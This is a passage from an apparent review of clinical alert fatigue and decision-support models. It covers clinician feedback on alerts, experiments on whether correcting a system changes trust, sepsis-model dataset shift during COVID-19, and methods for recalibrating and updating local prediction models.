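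In two rounds during 2020, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off ten and left 32 alone. The number of alerts fell by 71,227 a week, or about 15%, after an adjustment for changes in alerts that nobody had modified. More than half of that drop, 40,813 a week, came from one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness, which a primary care physician with no certification in building alerts had identified. The second round had more volunteers and covered more alerts, but removed fewer than half as many.

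McCoy and colleagues call the removed alerts "clicks busted", which overstates the time saved. Vanderbilt had about 43,000 interruptive alerts a week before the program, so at least 28,000 of the alerts removed must have been passive ones, which don't require a click. The organizers spent about 120 hours preparing the program, and participants spent from two hours to more than 20. The program aimed to improve safety and reduce burnout, but McCoy and colleagues report no measurements of patient harm or clinicians' satisfaction.

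In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed doctors and dentists at Gunma University Hospital in Japan, and 154 of 615 responded. Of those who prescribed, 81% thought there were too many alerts and 55% said they sometimes dismissed them unread, although 76% found alerts useful. The hospital removed two disliked types, which together appeared about 13,000 times a month, and looked at what happened to prescribing afterwards. One type only labeled a drug as "powerful". The other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, a number that reduces the hospital's payment under a government policy against excessive prescribing.

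Prescriptions for "powerful" drugs did not rise. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, so that alert may have slightly reduced such prescriptions even though doctors disliked it. Takizawa and colleagues observed no harm to patients, but they do not describe looking for it systematically, and they surveyed the doctors only once. Their analysis also dates the removal to the start of 2022, before the February survey that supposedly prompted it.

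Some false alarms can be identified from the patient's record without anyone reporting them. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug at the hospital, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Prescribers could choose "Allergy information not correct" as their override reason, but did so only 469 times.

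Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts. The higher figure seems unsafe, because it includes patients who received the drug only before staff recorded the allergy, and that dose may have caused the reaction. The lower figure is more convincing, but the study checked whether patients had received the drug again, not whether they had tolerated it. Clinicians' behavior doesn't show whether the alerts are safe to suppress either, since they overrode them almost equally often whether or not the patient had received the drug before. Nobody has yet tested what happens when the hospital suppresses these alerts.

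Bedside monitors at UCSF Health in San Francisco sounded an alarm when a patient's blood oxygen fell below 92%, which happened 58 times per patient per day. Wendy Horton, the health system's president of adult services, writes in Becker's Hospital Review that lowering the limit to 88% in a two-unit pilot cut alarms by 70% and delayed the detection of lower oxygen levels by only 11 seconds. AHRQ PSNet cites a study in which the same limit, combined with a 15-second delay, cut alarms by more than 80%.

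The new limit was almost certain to reduce alarms, because 70% of the old alarms were for patients whose oxygen never dropped below 88%. It is less clear whether any of those patients needed attention. An earlier UCSF proposal, for a related project on when to monitor oxygen continuously, included monthly tracking of emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care. Horton says that the hospital is still watching patients' outcomes and satisfaction, and that early feedback from the pilot has been very positive.

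### Reports about predictive models

Rubins and colleagues excluded predictive models from their study because the two health systems had not yet built equivalent feedback tools for them. The repair process they describe would also suit such models less well. A complaint about the beta-blocker alert led staff to a missing drug that they could add. But a sepsis model raises false alarms even when it works as intended, so a comment that one patient does not have sepsis does not necessarily mean the model is faulty.

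Reports are more informative when a model keeps making the same mistake. In the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described chest X-ray software that repeatedly misread nipple shadows or the wires of a heart monitor. They called a feedback function a "must-have" and wanted to mark a finding as right or wrong, show where the error was and perhaps add a short comment, all without leaving the program they use to read images. These were requests rather than results from a working tool.

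*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a feedback tool that clinicians can already use in an assistant based on a language model. Clinicians can rate each answer from 1 to 10, choose reasons such as "hallucination" (a false statement that the model made up), irrelevance or omission, and add comments. The project team sorts reported incidents as they arrive, reviews them at monthly meetings and gives priority to critical errors such as faulty clinical reasoning. The "omission" option lets clinicians report something the system left out, which they can't do with a button that appears only when an alert fires.

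Hospitals may get more feedback by asking about the patient than about the alert, because clinicians already assess patients as part of their work, while rating software is an extra task. At Johns Hopkins, TREWS prompted clinicians to say whether a flagged patient had sepsis, and they evaluated 89% of the flagged encounters. Clinicians at Mass General Brigham rated 0.03% of their alerts. The comparison is rough because TREWS produced far fewer alerts.

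### When the patients change

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give this as an example of dataset shift, in which a model performs worse because its current patients or data differ from those used to develop it. They explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the model was raising false alerts. One of the researchers chaired the hospital committee that decided to switch off the alerts.

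The number of alerts supports the nurses' complaint. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the rise in this share came from canceled surgeries, which left fewer of the healthier patients in the hospitals. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off alerts, their absence alone would have raised the share to only about 14%.

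Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model had become less accurate, and many of the new patients were severely ill, so a high score may often have correctly signalled danger. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are stretched, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. The nurses' reports showed that the alerts no longer suited the hospital's circumstances, which was reason enough to pause them.

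Finlayson and colleagues list other changes that clinicians may notice before technical staff do. A new blood test may change what a result means, a software update may alter the data that reach the model, or a hospital may start treating patients from a different area. They recommend that hospitals make it easy to report such concerns, acknowledge each report, and explain any action taken.

Changes outside the software can also make a fixed rule malfunction. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic and found that 11 caused nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians had overridden eight of these at a steady rate, but overrides of the other three were rising sharply. One of the three, which warned that a patient was not under the right infection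 precautions, surged in April 2023, mainly at one site.

A panel of more than 30 experts did not recognize the alert, and technical staff found no error in its logic. Override counts had shown when something changed, but it took interviews with staff at the site to learn why. Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who thought checking infection precautions was someone else's job. The reviewers recommended sending it silently to infection-control staff instead. They did not measure the effect on alert fatigue or patients.

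Clinicians are less likely to notice a gradual decline in the accuracy of alerts. Suppose the share of correct sepsis alerts falls from 25% to 15%. A nurse who sees 20 alerts would expect five correct ones before the change and three after it, a difference that chance alone often produces. Detecting the decline would require pooling results from many clinicians. Complaints about alerts also won't reveal that a model has started to miss more patients, because those patients never trigger an alert.

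## Does being able to correct the system increase trust and use?

The effect depends on what the correction does. People are much more likely to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its answers. Asking them to correct its mistakes so that it improves later has raised trust in some experiments and lowered it in others. Raising trust will also do harm if clinicians already believe a poor alert too readily.

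### Adjusting a model's answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a math test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers offered them a statistical model and told them its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own, and 32% of them chose the model. The model was chosen by 76% of those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and by 73% of those who could replace ten of the 20 forecasts.

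The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. This rose to 71% when they could move each forecast by up to either 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. People seem to want some control over the result, but not necessarily much. In a further experiment, letting people adjust another person's forecasts also raised the share who used them, from 21% to 41%.

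A third experiment tested whether people would keep using the model after seeing how wrong it could be. The 818 participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. Part of this difference may have arisen because the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen their own mistakes.

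Participants in these experiments were right to use the model more, because it forecast more accurately than they did. In the last ten forecasts, those who relied only on their own judgment were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. Adjusting the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles made no significant difference (17.9), but people who adjusted freely did worse (20.3). Participants had chosen these methods themselves, but free adjustment was also less accurate than no adjustment in the first ten forecasts, when the researchers assigned methods at random. In Lee and See's terms, people's overall trust in the model moved closer to the level its accuracy justified, but their resolution was poor because they could not tell which forecasts were wrong. If the model had been less accurate than their own judgment, being free to adjust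 it might have led them to use it too much.

Clinicians already have this kind of control over most alerts, because they can override them. The nearest hospital equivalent of the all-or-nothing choice is software that blocks an order outright. The forecasting results are therefore a reason to avoid such blocks where possible, and perhaps to let hospital units adjust their own alert thresholds. They provide little evidence about the effect of adding a button for reporting false alarms to a system that clinicians can already override. Dietvorst and colleagues also accept that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when people have information that the model lacks, as clinicians often do.

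### Pathologists who could steer a search

Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making*, tested a similar kind of control with doctors. Their tool, SMILY, searches for images that resemble a tissue sample so pathologists can compare the sample with previously diagnosed cases. Pathologists can steer the search by selecting part of the image, marking results that look useful, or moving a slider to request more or less of a feature such as fused glands, which help grade prostate cancer.

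Twelve pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed, three with SMILY and three with a conventional search tool. On seven-point scales, they rated SMILY's capability at 6.0 and the conventional tool's at 4.7, and their willingness to use each in practice at 5.6 and 2.7. All twelve preferred SMILY. Their diagnostic accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the tools, although the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

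The pathologists may have trusted SMILY because they could control it or because it worked better. In a separate test, pathologists rated how strongly a requested feature appeared in search results, without knowing which results came from the sliders. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the sliders and 2.6 without them. A control that visibly improves the results gives people a good reason to trust the tool more, but a false-alarm button rarely has such an immediate effect.

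In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians who used a system that let them explore the evidence behind its risk predictions. The clinicians felt more confident in their diagnoses and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The extra confidence is an improvement only if they had been too unsure before. Disagreeing with the system did not necessarily reduce their trust, as long as it showed plausible evidence for its prediction.

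### Being asked to correct mistakes

A clinician who reports a false alarm is correcting the system to help later patients. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested something closer to this. They had 153 online workers review 90 photographs in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. In 18 of the photographs, it had missed a face or put a box around something else. About half of the participants had to fix each mistake by deleting or drawing boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The others only marked the software's result for each photograph as right or wrong, and the researchers said they would collect these answers at the end.

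The software did not exist. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and decided in advance whether accuracy would rise from 70% to 90% over three rounds, fall from 90% to 70%, or stay at 80%.

Participants who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust scores. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better after spending time fixing them, but pass quickly over correct answers. The participants may also have resented the extra work. Their low estimates of the system's accuracy mean their trust was also less well calibrated.

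Besides the corrections, the two groups differed in whether they believed the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these influences in an experiment with 107 people, reusing the 2020 data for two of its four groups. Believing the system was learning made no significant difference. People who redrew the boxes had a worse opinion of how the system had changed than people who only marked photographs as right or wrong. But the difference in trust was not significant, and the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. The researchers' conclusion that corrections lowered trust therefore rests mainly on the 2020 result.

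The same researchers then ran two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, on a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each decision. Some participants corrected the subject, some corrected both the subject and the list of words, and others gave no feedback. Neither kind of correction significantly affected participants' trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. All three groups came to think the system was becoming more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the face experiment, participants had wrongly thought that system was becoming less accurate.

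Honeycutt and colleagues think that corrections do more damage when the right answer is a matter of fact, because each one exposes an obvious failure. The choice of the five most important words is partly a matter of opinion, so correcting it may feel more like teaching the system how one thinks. But they did not directly vary whether the answer was a matter of fact. Their explanation also doesn't fit well with the results for people who corrected only a passage's subject, which was a matter of fact, because their trust did not fall. Effort may explain the results at least as well, because switching between two subjects takes much less work than redrawing boxes.

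*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found that giving feedback could raise trust. In two experiments with 180 online workers each, participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". The model got 15 of the 20 right in one experiment and 18 in the other. Some participants saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Some could correct the model's answers, some could suggest three better words for each email, and others could do neither.

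With the weak model, giving feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Seeing explanations, which exposed the model's poor reasoning, lowered trust and increased frustration. Of the participants who saw explanations but could not give feedback, 73% said they would be frustrated using the model, compared with about a quarter of those who gave feedback without seeing explanations. With the strong model, feedback had no clear overall effect on trust. Asking people to suggest words without showing them the model's words lowered their trust, perhaps because they could not see why the model needed their help.

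People who suggested words to the weak model trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, even though they rated it as less accurate. They probably expected it to improve, because the researchers had promised to update it with their suggestions after the session. This expectation was reasonable, since the weak model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2% on average when the researchers later applied the suggestions, while the strong model gained only 1.4 percentage points. But 53% of the people who had given the weak model no feedback also expected it to correct an earlier mistake, although it had nothing new to learn from.

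### Why the results differ

The table compares what people could change in each experiment and when they thought it would take effect.

| Study | What people could change | When it took effect | Trust or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | The forecast itself | At once | Use rose from 32% to about 75%, and from 47% to 70% |
| Cai and colleagues | The search results | At once | Trust rose |
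| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Answers or key words | Promised for later | Trust rose |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | Answers or key words | Promised for later | No overall change; trust fell when people suggested words without seeing an explanation |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020, faces | Boxes around faces | Supposedly after each round | Trust fell |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, faces | Boxes around faces | Supposedly after each round, for some groups | No significant change |
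| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, textbooks | Subjects or key words | Supposedly after each round | No significant change |

Trust and use increased most clearly when people could control the result in front of them. Someone who suspects that a forecast is too high can lower it and benefit immediately, so the model's known flaws matter less. Correcting a box around a face, by contrast, is extra work on a photograph that is already finished.

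Correcting a system can also draw attention to its errors, but this should reduce trust only if people would otherwise have overlooked or forgotten them. In the email experiment, the explanations had already exposed the weak model's flaws, and feedback let people do something about them. A strong model makes few mistakes, so people have less to fix and may wonder why anyone is asking for their help.

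In the 2020 experiment, participants noticed when the system became more accurate, and were more confident that it was using their corrections than participants who saw no change. But they did not trust it significantly more. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies of human teams in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their suggestions, and less if the leader ignored them. They had expected the same of software. However, their experiment took about 14 minutes, and a clinician who works with an alert for months has more time to notice that it has improved.

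Reporting a false alarm has several features associated with lower trust: the clinician does extra work, focuses on an error and gets no benefit for the current patient. But these experiments required participants to give feedback, while clinicians usually do so voluntarily. A clinician who complains about an alert has already noticed the mistake and is probably annoyed, so complaining may not lower their trust much further. With only one rating for every few thousand alerts, the effect on the people who report can't change overall use much. Any large effect would have to come from better alerts or from clinicians hearing that the alerts had been fixed.

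### What TREWS users said

Clinicians who used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, said that having influence over it was one of several reasons they trusted it. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital, all of whom had used the system for at least six months.

None of the clinicians fully understood how the model worked. Some wrongly assumed that it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had. They did not think understanding how it assessed a particular patient would change their decisions, and they seldom had time to explore the more detailed explanations. They had learned what to expect by watching how it behaved with different patients. Many had started using it because a colleague or department head recommended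 it, or because they had seen how the developers tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled their own.

The clinicians also valued being able to question the developers and to adapt the display and the sensitivity of the alerts to their patients. Because of their feedback, TREWS at this hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, so that clinicians could check the warning against something they could see. Henry and colleagues think this probably increased trust. But waiting for visible signs, as the clinicians preferred, gives up some of the early warning that a predictive model can offer.

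One physician complained that the previous alert prompted them to reorder a lactate test every time they opened a patient's chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. TREWS, by contrast, let clinicians confirm an alert, dismiss it or pause it until more information was available. This gave them control over the alert for the current patient, as in the forecasting experiments, as well as a way to improve the system for later patients.

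These interviews can't show how much each influence mattered. The hospital introduced a better model, a new display, training and regular contact with the developers all at once, and the researchers interviewed only people who had kept using the system. TREWS also had a feedback button for questions about its behavior, but the study does not report how often clinicians pressed it or whether it affected their trust. As in the adoption study, some of the researchers had a financial interest in the system.

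A department head's recommendation may persuade a nurse to try an alert, but it does not help the nurse judge which alerts to believe. Direct experience can help with that if the nurse finds out what happened to the patients. Several clinicians worried that colleagues would come to rely on such systems and stop assessing patients for themselves. A rising rate of accepted alerts would not show whether this was happening.

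### Telling clinicians what changed

Some hospitals already try to tell clinicians what came of their reports. Honeycutt and colleagues review earlier research which found that people became frustrated when they could not see the effect of their feedback, sometimes more than if they could not give any. They also cite work which found that people contributed more to online or social groups when they learned how the group used their contributions. Both findings support replying to reports, but neither comes from research on clinicians and alerts.

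A specific reply should also help clinicians calibrate their trust. For the beta-blocker alert described earlier, a useful reply would be that the rule had not recognized carvedilol and now does. The clinician would then know that the earlier alerts were mostly false and that new ones deserve another look. A thank-you message might encourage more reports, but it would give the clinician no reason to treat the next alert differently.

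None of these studies compares clinicians who have a feedback channel with clinicians who use the same alerts without one, so they can't show how the channel itself affects alert use. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning units to receive a feedback button, a button plus replies, or neither. The alert would have to stay unchanged to separate the effect of being heard from the effect of better alerts. The hospital would also have to count responses to correct and false alerts separately.

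### Telling clinicians how patients fared

Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared. Some wanted evidence from clinical trials, while others said they would be persuaded if they dismissed an alert and later learned that the patient had sepsis. A hospital could easily show clinicians such cases, since it records which alerts they dismissed and which patients were later diagnosed with sepsis.

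But if the hospital reports only these cases, clinicians will think the alert is more reliable than it is. About one in eight TREWS dismissals was for a patient with sepsis. At that rate, a clinician who dismissed 40 alerts would have been wrong about five patients and right about 35. If they heard only about the five, they might begin accepting alerts indiscriminately, including many false ones. If they heard only about confirmed false alarms, they would think the alert is less reliable than it is.

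A report covering all 40 would be more useful. It would show that the clinician is usually right to dismiss alerts, but that a one-in-eight risk of sepsis may still justify examining those patients again a few hours later. It could also show which dismissals tend to be wrong, such as those for patients without the typical signs of sepsis. This could help clinicians judge which alerts to trust without making them trust every alert more.

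The report would also need to show when the patient became ill. If it labels a correct dismissal a mistake because the patient developed sepsis two days later, the clinician may learn to treat patients who don't need treatment.

Clinicians learn slowly from their own experience how often an alert is right. Estimating a true rate of 25% to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires the outcomes of roughly 72 alerts (1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.10²). A doctor who sees one alert a week would need almost a year and a half to see that many, and would have to remember every outcome accurately. A hospital that produces ten alerts a day would have enough outcomes in about a week, and could share the result with everyone. Such a figure would also suit the Dutch clinicians in Mingels (2026), *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*,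 who wanted performance measures more relevant to their work than the area under the curve.

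## How can corrections be used to recalibrate a local model?

Clinicians' corrections can help a hospital change when a model's alerts appear, how much risk the model assigns, or how it ranks patients. Only a better ranking lets the hospital cut false alarms without missing more patients, and a better ranking requires more information. Sepsis models trained on local data seem to perform somewhat better than untuned ones, although direct comparisons are scarce. Systems that learn from overrides are largely untested in practice.

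### Silencing alerts and moving the threshold

The smallest change is to silence the alert for one patient. A clinician who examines the patient and finds no sepsis can do this for a few hours without changing the model. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after every alert at their four health systems. Alerts fell substantially, but most of those that remained were false. In the similar simulation by Tuttle and colleagues described earlier, silencing left the model barely better than chance. But both simulations silenced alerts automatically. A clinician who silences an alert after examining the patient adds judgment that the software lacked, so fewer cases may be missed.

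Duke University Hospital tried silencing warnings in Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model that sends its warnings to a rapid response nurse. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) describes how the first version let nurses snooze a patient for 12 hours, which removed the patient from the screen. The second version had no snooze, and nurses instead moved patients who needed no further evaluation to a separate page, where they stayed visible.

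Software can also wait for repeated warnings before alerting anyone. In *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, a predicted risk above 50% counted as a warning, and an alert appeared only after several warnings within a set period. Waiting raised specificity from 80% to 97% and lowered sensitivity from 93% to 88%. About half of the test patients evidently had sepsis, far more than on a normal ward. If the same sensitivity and specificity held for 10,000 patients of whom 2% had sepsis, waiting would cut false alarms from about 1,950 to 320 and raise missed cases from 14 to 24. It would also delay some correct alerts.

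Moving the threshold affects every patient. The team at Duke chose a threshold partly by how many high-risk alerts one nurse could handle, which they agreed was up to four an hour. Clinical leaders then checked the choice by reviewing 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay.

The best threshold can also differ between groups of patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports a silent test of the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham. Across all patients, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, which caught 69% of cases, and 19.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. At every threshold, including scores that few patients reached, half or fewer of the flagged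 patients had sepsis.

### Correcting the probabilities

A model can rank patients well and still give risks that are too high or too low. Logistic recalibration corrects the risks with two numbers, which statisticians estimate from local patients whose outcomes they know. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* gives the formula, where *p* is the original prediction:

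ln[*p*(new) / (1 − *p*(new))] = *a* + *b* × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The quantity ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The intercept, *a*, raises or lowers every prediction. The slope, *b*, spreads the predictions out or draws them together. If the model is already well calibrated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

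Suppose a model's predictions average 20%, but only 10% of patients develop sepsis. The average prediction corresponds to odds of 0.25 and the observed rate to odds of 0.111. The intercept shift is the difference between their logarithms:

ln(0.111) − ln(0.25) = −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81

A patient with a predicted risk of 40% has log-odds of −0.41. Adding −0.81 gives −1.22, or a risk of about 23%. The same shift lowers a 20% risk to 10% and a 5% risk to 2.3%.

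This shortcut is approximate, because averaging risks is not the same as averaging log-odds. If half the patients had a predicted risk of 5% and the other half 35%, the log-odds would have to shift by about −0.90 to bring the average risk down to 10%. Statisticians find the exact shift by fitting a regression in which only the intercept can change, as *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* explains for models of recovery after a stroke.

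When predictions are too extreme, a slope below 1 pulls them toward the middle. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose observed risk is 25%. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%.

Recalibration requires outcomes for a representative sample of patients, including those who triggered no alert. Even with 1,100 patients, of whom 10% have sepsis, the observed rate is uncertain by nearly two percentage points in either direction. The few comments clinicians send through a feedback button can't provide such a sample, but a burst of complaints can still be a reason for a hospital to check the model's calibration.

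### Why fewer false alarms still cost missed cases

Recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so the area under the curve does not change.

Suppose the hospital in the example shows an alert when the predicted risk reaches 30%. After the shift of −0.81, only patients whose original prediction was at least 49% reach that level. This reduces the number of alerts, but raising the threshold from 30% to 49% on the original model would have produced exactly the same alerts. Some of the patients who no longer trigger an alert will have sepsis.

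*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* shows the same thing for a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. At the new site, the model's predicted odds were about six times too low (a difference of about 1.8 on the log-odds scale). Changing the intercept removed nearly all of this error, and changing the slope as well made the overall fit acceptable. Neither change made the model better at distinguishing patients who would develop the condition from those who would not.

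Recalibration is still worth doing, because it makes a threshold match the level of risk the hospital intended. In the sepsis example, patients with an original prediction of 30% had an actual risk of about 16%. If the hospital had decided that a 30% risk justifies an urgent examination, clinicians were examining many patients whose risk was well below that.

To remove more false alarms for each true one lost, the model needs information that tells them apart. The alert in the first section fired for 650 of 10,000 patients and was right for 160. Suppose clinicians keep commenting that flagged patients have just had surgery, which can raise the pulse and white-cell count without any infection. Staff check and find that 200 of the alerts are for such patients, and that only ten of those are right. If the model stopped flagging these patients, it would give 190 fewer false alarms and miss ten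 more cases, which is 19 false alarms removed for each extra missed case. Raising the threshold from "middle" to "high" in the earlier table removed only six or seven for each extra missed case.

### Adding variables and retraining

A hospital can add a variable such as recent surgery to the recalibration formula, alongside the original prediction. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* changes only the intercept and slope, on the grounds that adding variables is akin to developing a new model, which would need another validation on outside data.

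Statisticians can use a closed testing procedure to choose the smallest update that fits the data about as well as re-estimating the whole model. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* applied this procedure to a model built from a small sample. The procedure favored re-estimating the whole model, although the different versions performed almost equally well.

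Full retraining replaces all of the model's weights. Epic designed the second version of its sepsis model to be retrained this way, but the published tests don't show how much the retraining helps. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the model before switching it on, so the researchers could not say how it would have performed without tuning.

The nearest comparison of the model with and without local training comes from two Boston-area health systems. Mass General Brigham trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters. At a sensitivity of 60%, 20% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version at Tufts Medicine, where 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis at a sensitivity of 62%. That is about four false alarms for each true one with local training, and six without it. Sepsis was slightly more common at Tufts,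 which should have helped the untuned model. But the two studies identified sepsis differently, and their patients differ in other ways, so local training may not explain the whole gap. Even with local training, the scores at Mass General Brigham matched observed risks poorly.

*Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues, 2022) compared fixed and retrained sepsis models, though only in simulations, using data from 112,972 encounters at four hospitals between 2018 and 2022. In a scenario simulating a major event such as the COVID-19 pandemic, the fixed model ended with an area under the curve of 0.811 and the retrained one with 0.868. With more gradual changes in the patients, the figures were 0.853 and 0.874. These results are for a model built from decision trees, and retraining a neural network gave mixed results. The researchers,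 all employees or contractors of the company Dascena, suggest that retraining every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, is probably enough.

They also changed the definition of sepsis partway through. When they retrained the tree model on a mixture of old and new labels, it usually did worse than the model they had left alone, but retraining helped again once they relabeled all the old cases. A hospital that adds clinicians' corrections to its training data could run into the same problem, because a clinician who clicks "not sepsis" is giving a bedside opinion, while the original labels probably came from a formula based on laboratory results and orders. The alerts also change which patients receive treatment, and Sendak warns that anyone retraining Sepsis Watch will have to allow for this.

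### Updating continuously, with a limit on the damage

Frequent retraining on small numbers of patients can make a model worse. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to update the recalibration after every patient while limiting the possible harm. The method starts with a range of plausible values for the intercept and slope, centered on the current ones. When a patient's outcome becomes known, the method moves the range toward values that would have predicted that outcome better. If the starting range is narrow, it takes many patients to move the model far.

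The safeguard is a mathematical limit on how much worse the updated model can do than the original model left unchanged. The researchers measure the error of a prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For a patient who develops the disease, a prediction of 10% has an error of 2.30 and a prediction of 40% has an error of 0.92. Whatever patients arrive, the average extra error from updating stays below a limit that shrinks roughly in line with

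(*d* / *T*) × ln(1 + *T* / *d*)

where *d* is the number of quantities the method updates and *T* is the number of patients. For an intercept and slope, *d* is 2, and going from 500 patients to 5,000 cuts the limit to about a seventh. Updating 12 quantities instead of two makes the limit about four times as large at 500 patients. The protection is therefore strongest for small updates.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the records of 108,002 admissions to UCSF Health between 2012 and 2020, using a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They measured miscalibration with an index where 0 means perfect calibration. Updating the intercept and slope lowered it from 1.53 to 0.69, and a variant designed for a correction that changes over time lowered it to 0.45. The area under the curve barely changed, from 0.904 to about 0.907. Adding the patient's age,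 smoking history and history of the disease also made little difference, presumably because the original model already used all three.

The area under the curve rose to about 0.925 only when the researchers added a second model, which they kept retraining on all past patients. The second model alone did as well on this measure as the two combined, but its probabilities were less accurate. Combining the two also protects against a bad retraining. When the researchers simulated a sudden deterioration in the retrained model, the combined predictions got worse at first, then recovered as the method gave that model less weight.

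The limit applies to the average over all patients and the whole period, so an updated model can still do worse than the original for a while or for one group of patients. In another simulation, correcting two groups separately improved calibration in the smaller group and slightly worsened it in the larger one. The method also assumes that the hospital learns each patient's true outcome.

### Letting the model abstain

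A model may raise a false alarm because a patient is unlike those in its training data, or because much of the patient's data is missing. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data do not resemble either set closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" instead of estimating the patient's risk.

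The researchers tested the model on records from intensive care units and emergency departments at two US academic medical centers. It withheld predictions in about 20% of the time windows for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had no prediction in any relevant window, so withholding predictions caused few cases to be missed entirely.

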